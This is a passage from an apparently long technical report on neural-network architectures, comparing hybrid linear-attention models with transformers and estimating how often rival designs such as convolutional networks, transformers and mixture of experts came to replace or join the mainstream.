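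For a fully controlled test, the team trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to about a billion weights. They fitted the same formula to each family, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the prediction error, and *E* is the part of it that training cannot remove. With both exponents held at 0.22, *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is small, this 12% difference alone means the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to match the hybrid's data term. The team projects the transformer to need 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at a billion weights and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The pure recurrent model needed more data than the transformer at a billion weights but was projected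 to overtake it at larger sizes.

For a training run of 10²² operations, the formulas predict a 1.8% gap in prediction error between the hybrid and the transformer, but the uncertainty range includes zero. When the team checked the transformer formula against Olmo 3 32B, it missed by 1.7%. The measured result at 7 billion weights is therefore firmer evidence than any projection to larger scales.

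Pure state-space models show the same weakness in smaller tests. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) compared models of 100 million and 230 million weights. A hybrid with attention in every third layer had the best average score at both sizes, while the pure state-space model lagged mainly on LAMBADA, a last-word prediction test that depends on recall.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for the same pattern in the two Olmo models by comparing the probability each gave to every token of the same texts. On average, the hybrid gave the right word about 4% more probability when that word was a noun, verb or other content word, and 2.4% more when it was a word like "the" or "of". The advantage nearly disappeared on long stretches that repeated earlier text, and it was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. Recurrent layers seem to help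 a model track what a document is about, while attention does the copying and matching.

In October 2025, Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* described a 48-billion-weight model with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The model beat an equivalent full-attention model after both had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, used 75% less cache memory and produced text up to six times faster. Moonshot had reason to favour its own architecture, but the Allen Institute's result supports the same conclusion, and the Allen Institute had also built the transformer it was trying to beat.

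### Adoption, retreat and return

The first large hybrids came out in 2024. AI21's Jamba combined Mamba layers with occasional attention layers, and Google's Griffin combined a linear recurrence with attention over nearby tokens. Both were competitive with older transformers, such as Llama 2, but not with the best models of the day.

In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax went further with MiniMax-01, which used linear attention in seven of every eight layers and performed comparably to GPT-4o. MiniMax-M1 followed in June, but in October the company released M2 with ordinary attention in every layer. According to Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, MiniMax explained that linear attention had seemed fine on ordinary prompts but was less accurate in reasoning and in conversations with many turns. The recall weakness is a plausible cause, because long conversations and agents' work depend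 on recovering exact details from much earlier, such as a file name or an instruction. IBM also moved away from hybrids with Mamba layers, which were part of its Granite 4.0 family. The 30-billion-weight model in Granite 4.1, from April 2026, has attention in all 64 layers.

Other developers were moving the opposite way, toward combining linear layers with attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer in 2025, and Alibaba adopted this design for its main Qwen3.5 model in February 2026, with 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 attention layers. Ant Group's Ling 2.5 used 70 linear layers and 10 attention layers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June, has 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers. Kimi K3 followed in July with 69 linear layers and 24 attention layers, at 2.8 trillion weights. In August the Chinese company Z.ai used 34 linear layers and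 11 attention layers in its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, but its flagship GLM-5.4, announced in November, has no linear layers.

Hybrids remain a minority. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 101 open-weight models up to about September 2026, some of them variants of one another. Fifteen contain Gated DeltaNet or a similar linear layer, and seven contain Mamba or another recurrent layer. Only xLSTM 7B has no attention.

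In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave these scores to the autumn's strongest open-weight models in its comparison, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*. They come from a newer version of its index than Kimi K3.1 Pro's October score of 55, and are all lower.

| Model | Score | How its layers mix information |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 69 linear attention, 24 sparse attention |
| Tencent Hy4 | 35 | 78 sparse attention |
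| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 38 compressed sparse attention, 2 nearby tokens only |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | Sparse attention, if it follows the almost equally large GLM-5.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 40 nearby tokens only, 8 full attention |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | 60 nearby tokens only, 10 full attention |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 30 | 63 linear attention, 9 full attention |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 72 sparse attention |

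Two of the eight are hybrids, and one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, leads by 11 points. Linear attention can't be the only reason for that lead, because the model also uses 104 billion weights per token, twice as many as any other model in the table. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot's estimate that K3 improved about 2.5 times as much per unit of training computation as its predecessor, through the combined effect of linear attention, a new way of connecting layers, a sparser use of weights and better data.

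### The transformer's own answer

Six of the eight models use no linear attention and still handle long texts, because transformer developers found other ways to reduce computation. The simplest is to let most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. A more ambitious one is sparse attention, in which a small learned component scores the earlier tokens using little compute and passes the highest-scoring ones to full attention. DeepSeek's version selects up to 2,048 tokens per query, so full attention takes the same compute per query at a million tokens as at 10,000, though the scoring still has to cover the whole text.

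Sparse attention keeps the original keys and values, so any token remains available for exact recall, but the cache keeps growing. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot combined the two approaches in K3.1 Pro, which keeps K3's linear layers and makes the remaining attention sparse. His gallery lists its cache at 33 kilobytes per token, up from K3's 27.

Even the memory advantage of hybrids is now in doubt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose layers share compressed caches, adds about 3 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 10 for the hybrid Ling 3.1 Flash. The difference in the models' sizes is too small to explain the gap. After giving up linear attention, MiniMax used sparse attention in 57 of the 60 layers of its M3 model in June 2026 and in all 60 layers of its successor in October.

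### Whose win a hybrid is

Kimi K3 shows that a model that depends on linear attention can reach the frontier. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* places it third on Artificial Analysis's index at its release, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5 beat it on a test of agents doing office work. Kimi K3's successor was still well within the six-month limit in early December.

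Linear attention belongs in the absorbed class whether hybrids are described as transformers with some layers that need less compute or as recurrent models that keep a few attention layers for recall. The second description suits Kimi K3, in which 74% of the layers are linear. Hybrids are not known to be a majority at the frontier, but if closed labs turned out to have adopted them widely, linear attention would count as a replacement under the second description but still as absorbed under the first. The same ambiguity could make it hard to settle a public wager on whether a transformer-like model will still lead language benchmarks at the start of 2027.

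A stricter reading counts only models that use no attention, the kind Mamba's more ambitious advocates had in mind. None of these models is near the frontier. On this reading, Mamba could not be scored until December 2028, and linear attention, now six years old, would be a niche tool at best.

The evidence favours putting state-space models and linear attention in the absorbed class rather than a bolder one, because linear layers are easier to do without than standard attention. Every hybrid near the top keeps some standard attention, and models without it do worse on recall tests. Six of the eight leading open-weight models have no linear layers.

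## Deep convolutional networks, transformers and mixture of experts

Of the rivals covered so far, only linear attention is used in a known frontier model. A success rate based on those cases alone would be too low, because parts of today's mainstream also began as outsiders. Deep convolutional networks took over computer vision after 2012, and transformers took over language processing after 2017. Mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of a large model, took about 34 years to become standard. The evidence for each was much weaker shortly before it succeeded, though all three look inevitable now.

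### Computer vision before 2012

The best image-recognition systems of 2010 and 2011 worked in three stages. The first described small patches of the image with hand-designed features. SIFT, the best known of these, divides the area around a point into a 4 × 4 grid and measures how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions in each square, which gives 128 numbers. The second stage merged thousands of these descriptions into one list of numbers for the whole image. The Fisher vector method did this by comparing the patches with a set of typical ones and recording the average and spread of the differences. With 256 typical patches and descriptions compressed to 64 numbers, the list has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 entries. Only the third stage learned from labelled images, usually with a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between categories.

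*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that made these systems comparable. From 2010, every team got the same set of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A system could name five categories for each test picture and erred if none was right. The winners' error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

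Few vision researchers expected neural networks to do better. Jitendra Malik, a self-described sceptic, recalled in Communications of the ACM that neural networks had succeeded mainly on datasets such as MNIST, which his field regarded as toys. He told Geoffrey Hinton that only results on real-world datasets would convince the field. Researchers also worried, on theoretical grounds, that training might end in a poor solution because gradient descent finds only local minima. In the 1980s they had found networks with many layers very hard to train, and many concluded that training one from random weights was too difficult. Around 2012 the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

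Most of these reasons were sensible. Neural networks had produced little on general photographs, but the sceptics wrongly blamed the method when the problem was that datasets and computers were too small. One strong hint that the method could work came in 2011. Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that his group's convolutional networks, trained on GPUs, won a traffic-sign contest that year with half the error rate of people and a third that of the nearest competitor. But traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, so a sceptic could reasonably treat this as another narrow result.

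### AlexNet's margin

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight learned layers and 60 million weights that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the next-best team. The hand-designed systems had stopped improving, since 26.2% was slightly worse than the 2011 winner's result, though some categories had changed in between. AlexNet's lead was four times the field's improvement from 2010 to 2011.

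The 16.4% error rate came from averaging five networks. One network alone got 18.2%, which would still have won by eight points. The 15.3% that many accounts give includes two more networks that were first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures, so the systems being compared were not trained on the same data.

Training one AlexNet network took five to six days on two gaming GPUs with three gigabytes of memory each. Krizhevsky and his coauthors did not report how much computation their competitors used, so AlexNet beat them with equal data but not necessarily with equal computation. Competitors could use GPUs too, and the University of Amsterdam had trained the support vector machine in its 2011 entry on one. But convolution suited GPUs better because it applies the same small multiplication at every position. Krizhevsky's group also wrote its own fast GPU version of convolution. The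 group predicted that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would improve its results without any new ideas.

Malik, who saw the group present AlexNet, recalled that people doubted whether other teams could reproduce it and whether it would work for tasks such as finding and outlining objects. The second doubt was justified for about a year. The winner of ImageNet's 2013 object-detection contest still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. In the main contest, however, the vast majority of 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, as did almost all the teams in 2014. Detection scores also nearly doubled in 2014.

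Larger and deeper networks then reduced the error every year or two. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 6.7% for 2014, 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, when the organisers retired the contest. A trained person gets about 5% wrong.

### Transformers against LSTMs

In early 2017 the standard tool for translation was the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps, combined with an attention step that let it use information from the source sentence as it produced the translation. Google built its 2016 translation system, GNMT, this way. An LSTM processes a sentence one token at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so a GPU with thousands of circuits is idle much of the time.

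*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrent network and kept attention, so all positions in a sentence could be processed at once during training. Attention also took less arithmetic than recurrence at typical translation lengths. Leaving out constant factors, processing a sentence of *n* = 50 tokens in a network of width *d* = 512 takes *n*²*d* = 1.3 million operations in an attention layer and *nd*² = 13 million in a recurrent layer. Attention needs more arithmetic than recurrence when the number of tokens exceeds the network's width.

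The table shows their results on two standard translation tests. BLEU measures how closely the output matches human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. Computation is in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

| System | German: BLEU | German: computation | French: BLEU | French: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM) | 24.6 | 23 | 39.9 | 140 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 150 |
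| LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.0 | 20 | 40.6 | 120 |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

"Attention Is All You Need" reports that the large transformer beat GNMT by almost four BLEU points on English-to-German translation with the same amount of training computation, and that the small one beat it with a seventh as much. On English-to-French, the small transformer lost to GNMT, but the large one won with a sixth as much computation. The large model's French score is uncertain because another section of the paper gives a lower figure of 41.0. That would still beat every earlier single system, but not the best ensembles, which scored 41.2 and 41.3.

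Some of the transformer's lead came from the training recipe. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google gave an LSTM system several of the transformer's improvements, including attention with many heads, extra normalisation of each layer and training targets that discourage overconfidence. The team included two of the transformer's inventors. Their improved LSTM scored 28.5 on German against 27.9 for the large transformer, and 41.0 on French against 40.7. It had almost the same number of weights and used 10% less arithmetic per sentence.

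An observer in April 2018 could therefore have concluded, correctly, that recurrence was still competitive on quality. But the LSTM used more hardware. One GPU processed 30 sentence pairs a second with the LSTM and 50 with the transformer, so Chen and colleagues trained the LSTM on 32 GPUs and the transformer on 16. Both took 120 hours to train on French, so the LSTM used twice as many GPU-hours to score a quarter of a point higher.

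Other groups had already adopted the transformer. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that virtually all systems in the main 2018 translation contest used it, about a year after it was published. By the end of 2018, leading language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT were transformers too. Merity (2019), in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, objected that the field had followed a fashion. His LSTM model with a single attention head came close to the best results on enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text byte by byte, after about a day of training on one GPU.

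### What scale revealed

Merity's objection is hard to refute with small models, so the evidence had to come from larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of weights, trained on the same web text with windows of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the window as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens. The likely cause is that LSTMs, like state-space models, have a fixed-size state.

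Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more computation an LSTM needs to reach the same prediction error. Let ε be the part of the error that training can still remove. If it falls as *aC*⁻ᵖ with computation *C* for the LSTM and as *bC*⁻𐞥 for the transformer, the ratio of computation at equal error is

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} = \frac{(a/\varepsilon)^{1/p}}{(b/\varepsilon)^{1/q}} \;\propto\; \varepsilon^{-(1/p\,-\,1/q)}$$

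Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer has a larger scaling exponent than the LSTM, so its advantage grows with scale. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy error threshold and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2017 gave a factor of about 77. The improvements to transformers since 2017 that they tested, such as better activation functions and positional encodings, did not change the exponent.

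These figures probably overstate the case against recurrence itself. The models had at most 29 million weights, so the factor of 77 is an extrapolation, and the LSTM had only a single layer and no attention. The LSTMs that kept up with transformers in 2018 and 2019 all had attention. The studies suggest that attention over the whole text was what mattered at scale, and that removing the recurrent network mostly made training faster. That fits the later success of hybrids that keep some attention layers.

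### How mixture of experts routes tokens

The third winner leaves the flow of information between tokens alone and changes the feed-forward step. In an ordinary network every weight takes part in every calculation, so doubling the number of weights doubles the computation per token. A mixture-of-experts layer holds many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a gate that selects a few of them for each token. For an input *x* its output is

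$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where *E*ᵢ is an expert and *g*ᵢ its share. Suppose the gate gives four experts the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 and may choose two. It keeps the first two and turns their scores into shares with a softmax, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. The other shares are exactly zero, so the computer skips those experts and the layer does half the work. With thousands of experts, the saving is enormous.

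*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced mixture of experts with very small networks, splitting the task of telling vowels apart into parts that simple experts could solve. Hinton, one of the inventors, and Steven Nowlan compared such a system with a single backpropagation network on vowel recognition in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*. Over the next two decades researchers built mixtures from support vector machines and other statistical models, usually with one gate for the whole system. In 2013 David Eigen and colleagues used two such mixtures as layers inside a deep network. Nobody had yet shown a large gain in quality or speed from switching off parts of a network, so an observer in 2016 would have had good reason to consider mixture of experts a niche technique at best.

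### The sparse version of 2017

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) blamed the earlier failures partly on hardware. GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, so skipping individual neurons gains little. Shazeer and colleagues switched whole experts on and off instead. They also had to give each expert many tokens at once, because GPUs are designed for large batches. If each token in a batch of 1,024 goes to 4 of 4,096 experts, each expert gets only one token on average. Pooling the tokens from 32 GPUs raises that average to 32, and also pooling 20 successive words of each text raises it to 640.

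A second difficulty was that the gate tended to favour a few experts, which got more training, became better and attracted still more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the training error that grows as the experts' total shares become more unequal. Before scaling, the penalty is the square of the shares' standard deviation divided by their mean. If two experts have total shares of 3 and 1, it is (1/2)² = 0.25, and if both have 2, it is zero.

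"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" tested a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers on the 1-Billion-Word benchmark, where a model predicts the next word in news sentences. With four experts active and computation held constant, increasing the total from 4 experts to 4,096 lowered perplexity by 24%. The largest run reached a perplexity of 28.0 after ten passes through the data, using 143 million operations per word. The best previously published LSTM used 151 million and reached 34.7 after ten passes and 30.6 after a hundred. A mixture-of-experts model with 6% of that LSTM's computation scored 34.1 after ten passes.

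The sparsely gated mixture of experts was a clear win at matched computation, on a test where others had worked hard. A few months later, it had the best single-model results of the earlier systems in the transformer paper's translation table, though the transformer beat it. Noam Shazeer helped invent both methods.

### Slow adoption of mixture of experts

Transformers displaced LSTMs in about a year, but mixture of experts took about eight years to become standard. Google continued with GShard, a translation model, in 2020, and the Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion weights, in 2021. Work outside Google followed, and *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) lists research on speech recognition and on software for training mixture-of-experts models at scale. The most capable models with published designs, such as GPT-3, still used every weight for every token. The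 French company Mistral released Mixtral, a strong open-weight model with eight experts per layer, in December 2023. DeepSeek-V3 followed a year later, using 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. In 2025 Meta's Llama 4, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 all used experts, and Google has confirmed that Gemini 3 Pro, a closed frontier model, does too. Moonshot kept the design for Kimi K3 in 2026.

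The modest size of the gain probably explains much of the delay. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2 from the literature for mixture of experts, compared with their own figure of 77 for the change from LSTMs to transformers. A laboratory has little reason to accept harder engineering to halve the cost of a small training run, but the same proportional saving is worth a great deal when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

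### Years from proposal to frontier

| Proposal | First version | First clear win | General use | Years to the win | Years from win to general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks | 1980, or 1989 with backpropagation | 2012, ImageNet | 2013–2014 | 32, or 23 | 1–2 |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2017, translation | 2018 | 0 | About 1 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017, 1-Billion-Word benchmark | About 2025 | 26 | About 8 |

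Some of these dates depend on which events are counted. Counting Schmidhuber's win in a traffic-sign contest as the first would move the date for convolutional networks a year earlier. Counting from the first translation systems with attention, in 2014, would give transformers a three-year delay. The 32 years for convolutional networks also overstate how long the idea took to mature, because the ImageNet contest started only in 2010 and earlier tests were too small to be conclusive.

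The three proposals differed far more in how long they took to achieve their first win than in how long other groups then took to follow. Deep convolutional networks and mixture of experts each spent more than twenty years in the lower half of the outcome table. AlexNet needed GPUs and a million labelled pictures, and mixture of experts needed a new gate and new ways to distribute the work. The transformer won in the paper that introduced it.

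Deep convolutional networks and transformers both count as having replaced the mainstream, though convolutional networks did so only within computer vision. Mixture of experts belongs in the absorbed class because each expert is an ordinary feed-forward network trained by backpropagation, the rest of the transformer is unchanged, and Shazeer and colleagues presented the layer as a component from the start. For the same reasons, it is debatable whether mixture of experts was a rival at all. It would still fit a literal reading of the outcome table's top row, since most frontier models now appear to use it in place of the ordinary feed-forward step.

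### Early signs, and losing cases that had them

| Early sign | Deep convolutional networks | Transformers | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won at comparable computation | Not measured | Yes | Yes |
| Suited GPUs | Yes | Yes | Only after redesign |
| Improved with scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other groups adopted it within about two years | Yes | Yes | Few did |

Improvement with scale is the only sign that all three showed without qualification. Three cases are few, and anyone who picks signs after seeing the winners will find some that fit, so the signs must also be checked against the approaches that lost.

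Quick adoption alone predicts little about whether an architecture will reach the frontier. More than fifteen laboratories started projects on cellular chips, and scientists in many fields took up Kolmogorov–Arnold networks within two years. Mamba layers spread as quickly, but the models near the frontier that use them also keep attention. A benchmark win isn't enough either. Capsule networks beat a convolutional network on MNIST with a quarter of the weights, but they ran badly on GPUs and fell far behind on larger images. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, the Universal Transformer, which repeats the same layers, did slightly better than ordinary transformers with the same number of weights but needed more computation per weight.

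The improved LSTM of 2018 beat the transformer on both language pairs with slightly less arithmetic. But it was less suited to GPUs, and later scaling studies found that plain LSTMs performed worse than transformers.

ConvS2S, a convolutional translation system that Facebook researchers published in May 2017, is the hardest case to classify. It beat GNMT on German with less than half the computation and on French with about the same. During training it processed all the words of a sentence at once, which suits GPUs. For a few weeks, it had as good a claim to succeed the LSTM as the transformer had when it was published in June. When Chen and colleagues trained ConvS2S and the large transformer on French, ConvS2S needed 62 passes through the data and 438 hours on 32 GPUs, while the transformer needed 8 passes and 120 hours on 16.

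The evidence in mid-2017 therefore showed that the LSTM could be overtaken, but it was unclear what would replace it until researchers compared the candidates under the same conditions. Comparing how the architectures scaled would have been more informative. Kaplan and colleagues published such a comparison in 2020, when most laboratories had already switched to transformers, and they did not include a convolutional model.

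## How often the claims held up

In June 2017, a laboratory choosing between the transformer and ConvS2S had only a few translation scores to go on. With so little evidence on one proposal, it helps to know how similar proposals have usually fared. Eighteen proposals since 1985 are similar enough to compare. This report has already discussed twelve of them, and the other six need only a brief introduction.

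Boltzmann machines, introduced in 1985, learn by comparing how the network behaves when some of its units are fixed to training data with how it behaves when it runs freely. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues stacked a simplified version into deep belief networks, which they trained one layer at a time. This helped revive interest in deep learning, but within about six years better starting weights and larger datasets had made layer-by-layer training unnecessary. Physicists still use the simplified version to describe quantum states.

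Extreme learning machines, introduced in 2004, are like reservoirs without the feedback. They have a random hidden layer and an output fitted by regression, and engineers use them for small prediction problems. Jeff Hawkins set out hierarchical temporal memory the same year, basing it on the layout of the brain's cortex. His company Numenta used it to detect anomalies in data streams but later moved on to other designs, and few outsiders seem to rely on it.

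Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from December 2022, is one of the best-known recent attempts to replace backpropagation. It swaps the backward pass for a second forward pass on deliberately wrong data, and each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to wrong data. Hinton found it slower and slightly less accurate on small problems, and doubted that it would replace backpropagation where power is plentiful.

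Liquid networks, introduced in 2020, have neurons whose speed of response depends on their input. Their inventors founded Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, but its LFM2 models consist mostly of short convolutions, with some attention. Text diffusion models have existed at small scale since about 2021, but the ambition to match ordinary large language models can fairly be dated to LLaDA, from 2025.

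| Proposal | Year | Kind of claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machines, deep belief networks | 1985, 2006 | Accuracy | Niche use |
| Cellular neural networks | 1988 | Efficiency | Niche use |
| Deep convolutional networks | 1989 | Accuracy | Replaced the mainstream (in vision) |
| Chaotic neural networks | 1990 | Accuracy, theory | No lasting use |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Efficiency | Absorbed |
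| Hyperdimensional computing | 1995 | Theory, efficiency | Niche use |
| Spiking neural networks | 1997 | Theory, efficiency | Niche use |
| Reservoir computing | 2001 | Accuracy, efficiency | Niche use |
| Extreme learning machines | 2004 | Efficiency | Niche use |
| Hierarchical temporal memory | 2004 | Theory | No lasting use |
| Transformers | 2017 | Accuracy, efficiency | Replaced the mainstream |
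| Capsule networks | 2017 | Accuracy | No lasting use |
| Linear attention, state-space models | 2020 | Efficiency | Absorbed |
| Liquid networks | 2020 | Efficiency | Niche use (generously) |
| Forward-forward | 2022 | Theory, efficiency | Too early to score |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | 2024 | Accuracy, theory | Niche use (provisional) |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 2025 | Accuracy | Too early to score |
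| Text diffusion models | 2025 | Efficiency | Too early to score |

Of the fifteen scored proposals, two replaced the mainstream, two became components of it, eight found a niche and three came to nothing. Many claims held in a narrower form than advocates had hoped. For instance, reservoirs train quickly and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks fit formulas well, but neither advantage carried over to language.

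None of the five scored proposals with a theoretical claim reached the frontier, while four of the other ten did. That might mean resemblance to the brain or an elegant theorem is a poor guide to which networks work. But the pattern is only suggestive, because if the four successes were distributed at random among the fifteen proposals, all four would be in the group of ten about 15% of the time.

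### The chance for a single proposal

Dividing successes by attempts would give rivals with no wins a chance of zero, which is too confident for such a small sample. The rule of succession, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the record. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance for the next attempt is

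$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The simplest set of past cases is the eight rivals that are covered at length, have a score and are not part of the standard design. They are spiking, cellular, chaotic, reservoir, hyperdimensional, capsule and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, and linear attention with its state-space relatives. None of them replaced the mainstream, so the estimate is 10%. Other sets of cases give quite different estimates.

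| Cases counted | Number | Replaced the mainstream | Estimated chance | Replaced or absorbed | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight rivals | 8 | 0 | 10% | 1 | 20% |
| With Boltzmann machines, extreme learning machines, hierarchical temporal memory and liquid networks | 12 | 0 | 7% | 1 | 14% |
| The eight rivals and the three past winners | 11 | 2 | 23% | 4 | 38% |
| All fifteen scored proposals | 15 | 2 | 18% | 4 | 29% |
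| Only those trained with ordinary backpropagation | 7 | 2 | 33% | 4 | 56% |
| Only the others | 8 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |

The 23% is too high to use as a forecast, because convolutional networks, transformers and mixture of experts are on the list only because they succeeded. But leaving them out makes the estimate too low, because rivals that succeeded in the past now count as mainstream.

Counting more past winners as rivals would raise the estimate further. Translation systems built on LSTMs displaced older statistical ones around 2016, and diffusion models displaced earlier image generators a few years later. Adding both gives four replacements in seventeen cases and raises the estimate to 26%. Without those additions, if the table is missing fifteen proposals that had a research literature and faded, the record becomes two in thirty and the estimate falls to 9%. Failures are much easier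 to forget than winners, so a figure near 10% for a new proposal seems more reasonable than one near 20%.

Success rates differ most by how far a proposal departs from existing practice. All four successes kept ordinary backpropagation and changed what the layers compute. This division is also the easiest to abuse, since nobody drew it before seeing the results. One plausible explanation for it is that a laboratory can try a proposal of this kind with the software, chips and staff it already has.

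All of these percentages are rough. With no replacements in eight cases, the rule of succession still leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above 28%. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to rates near zero and one, lowers the 10% estimate to below 6%. The estimates also depend on how cases are classified. If only models without any attention counted as successes for linear attention, it would have none, and the eight rivals' estimated chance of reaching the frontier would drop from 20% to 10%.

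### Retests under equal conditions

The inventors of a new design usually run the first comparison themselves, but a few research groups have tested many designs at once, on the same data and with the same settings. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of changes to the transformer this way, in models with about 223 million weights. It kept either the number of weights or the amount of arithmetic roughly constant where possible, and measured prediction on web text, three language tasks and translation.

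Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mostly either small changes, such as a different activation function, or changes that added weights or slowed the model down. Some of the helpful changes had been invented in the codebase the group used for its tests, which suggests that a gain may depend on implementation details. The group asked the inventors of twelve techniques to check its code, and the six who replied confirmed it was correct.

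Fixed settings might have been unfair to some designs, so the group tried 25 versions of the Universal Transformer. That design had started with an error of 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer. According to a later study, 23 of the 25 versions still fell short.

The changes that passed in 2021 have done well since. Many open-weight models now use the simpler normalisation and one of the activation functions that passed. Mixture of experts also passed and has become standard.

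Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, added size to the comparison, training more than 100 models of ten architectures with between 15 million and 40 billion weights. The plain transformer improved most reliably as models grew, though other designs were sometimes better at a particular size. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, scored 57.1 on a set of language-understanding tests and the plain transformer scored 56.9. At the largest size, the Evolved Transformer scored 78.3 and the plain transformer 81.5.

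In hindsight, the study was most misleading about linear attention. Between two of the model sizes, the prediction score of a linear-attention model called Performer improved by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have given up on linear attention altogether, but four years later an improved version reached the frontier in hybrid models.

The newest retest is *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Tencent. It compared nineteen newer changes with a baseline of 1.2 billion weights. Every model trained on the same 23 billion tokens and was scored on its average over twelve tests. Three training runs of the baseline with different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so a claimed gain of less than half a point could be luck.

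Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt and seven made no clear difference. But if someone tests nineteen useless changes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

Two improvements remained after a correction for this. One, a different placement of the normalisation steps, failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, sets small attention shares to exactly zero. It gained 0.9 points at 1.2 billion weights and about as much at 3 billion.

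That leaves one clear success in nineteen. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about five of the more than forty changes in the 2021 study were meaningful improvements. Their strict threshold may have discarded some real gains, since all seven promising changes that they successfully trained at 3 billion weights beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But they trained only one baseline at that size, and one unlucky run would produce the same pattern.

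A change that works at large scale can also fail in small-scale tests. Attention Residuals let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, they lowered the average score by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion weights and 6.7 at 3 billion. Kimi K3 uses a version of them. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, a model with Attention Residuals matched a standard model's performance with 20% less training computation in Moonshot's own experiments. The two groups tested different variants, and Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusions to the sizes they tried.

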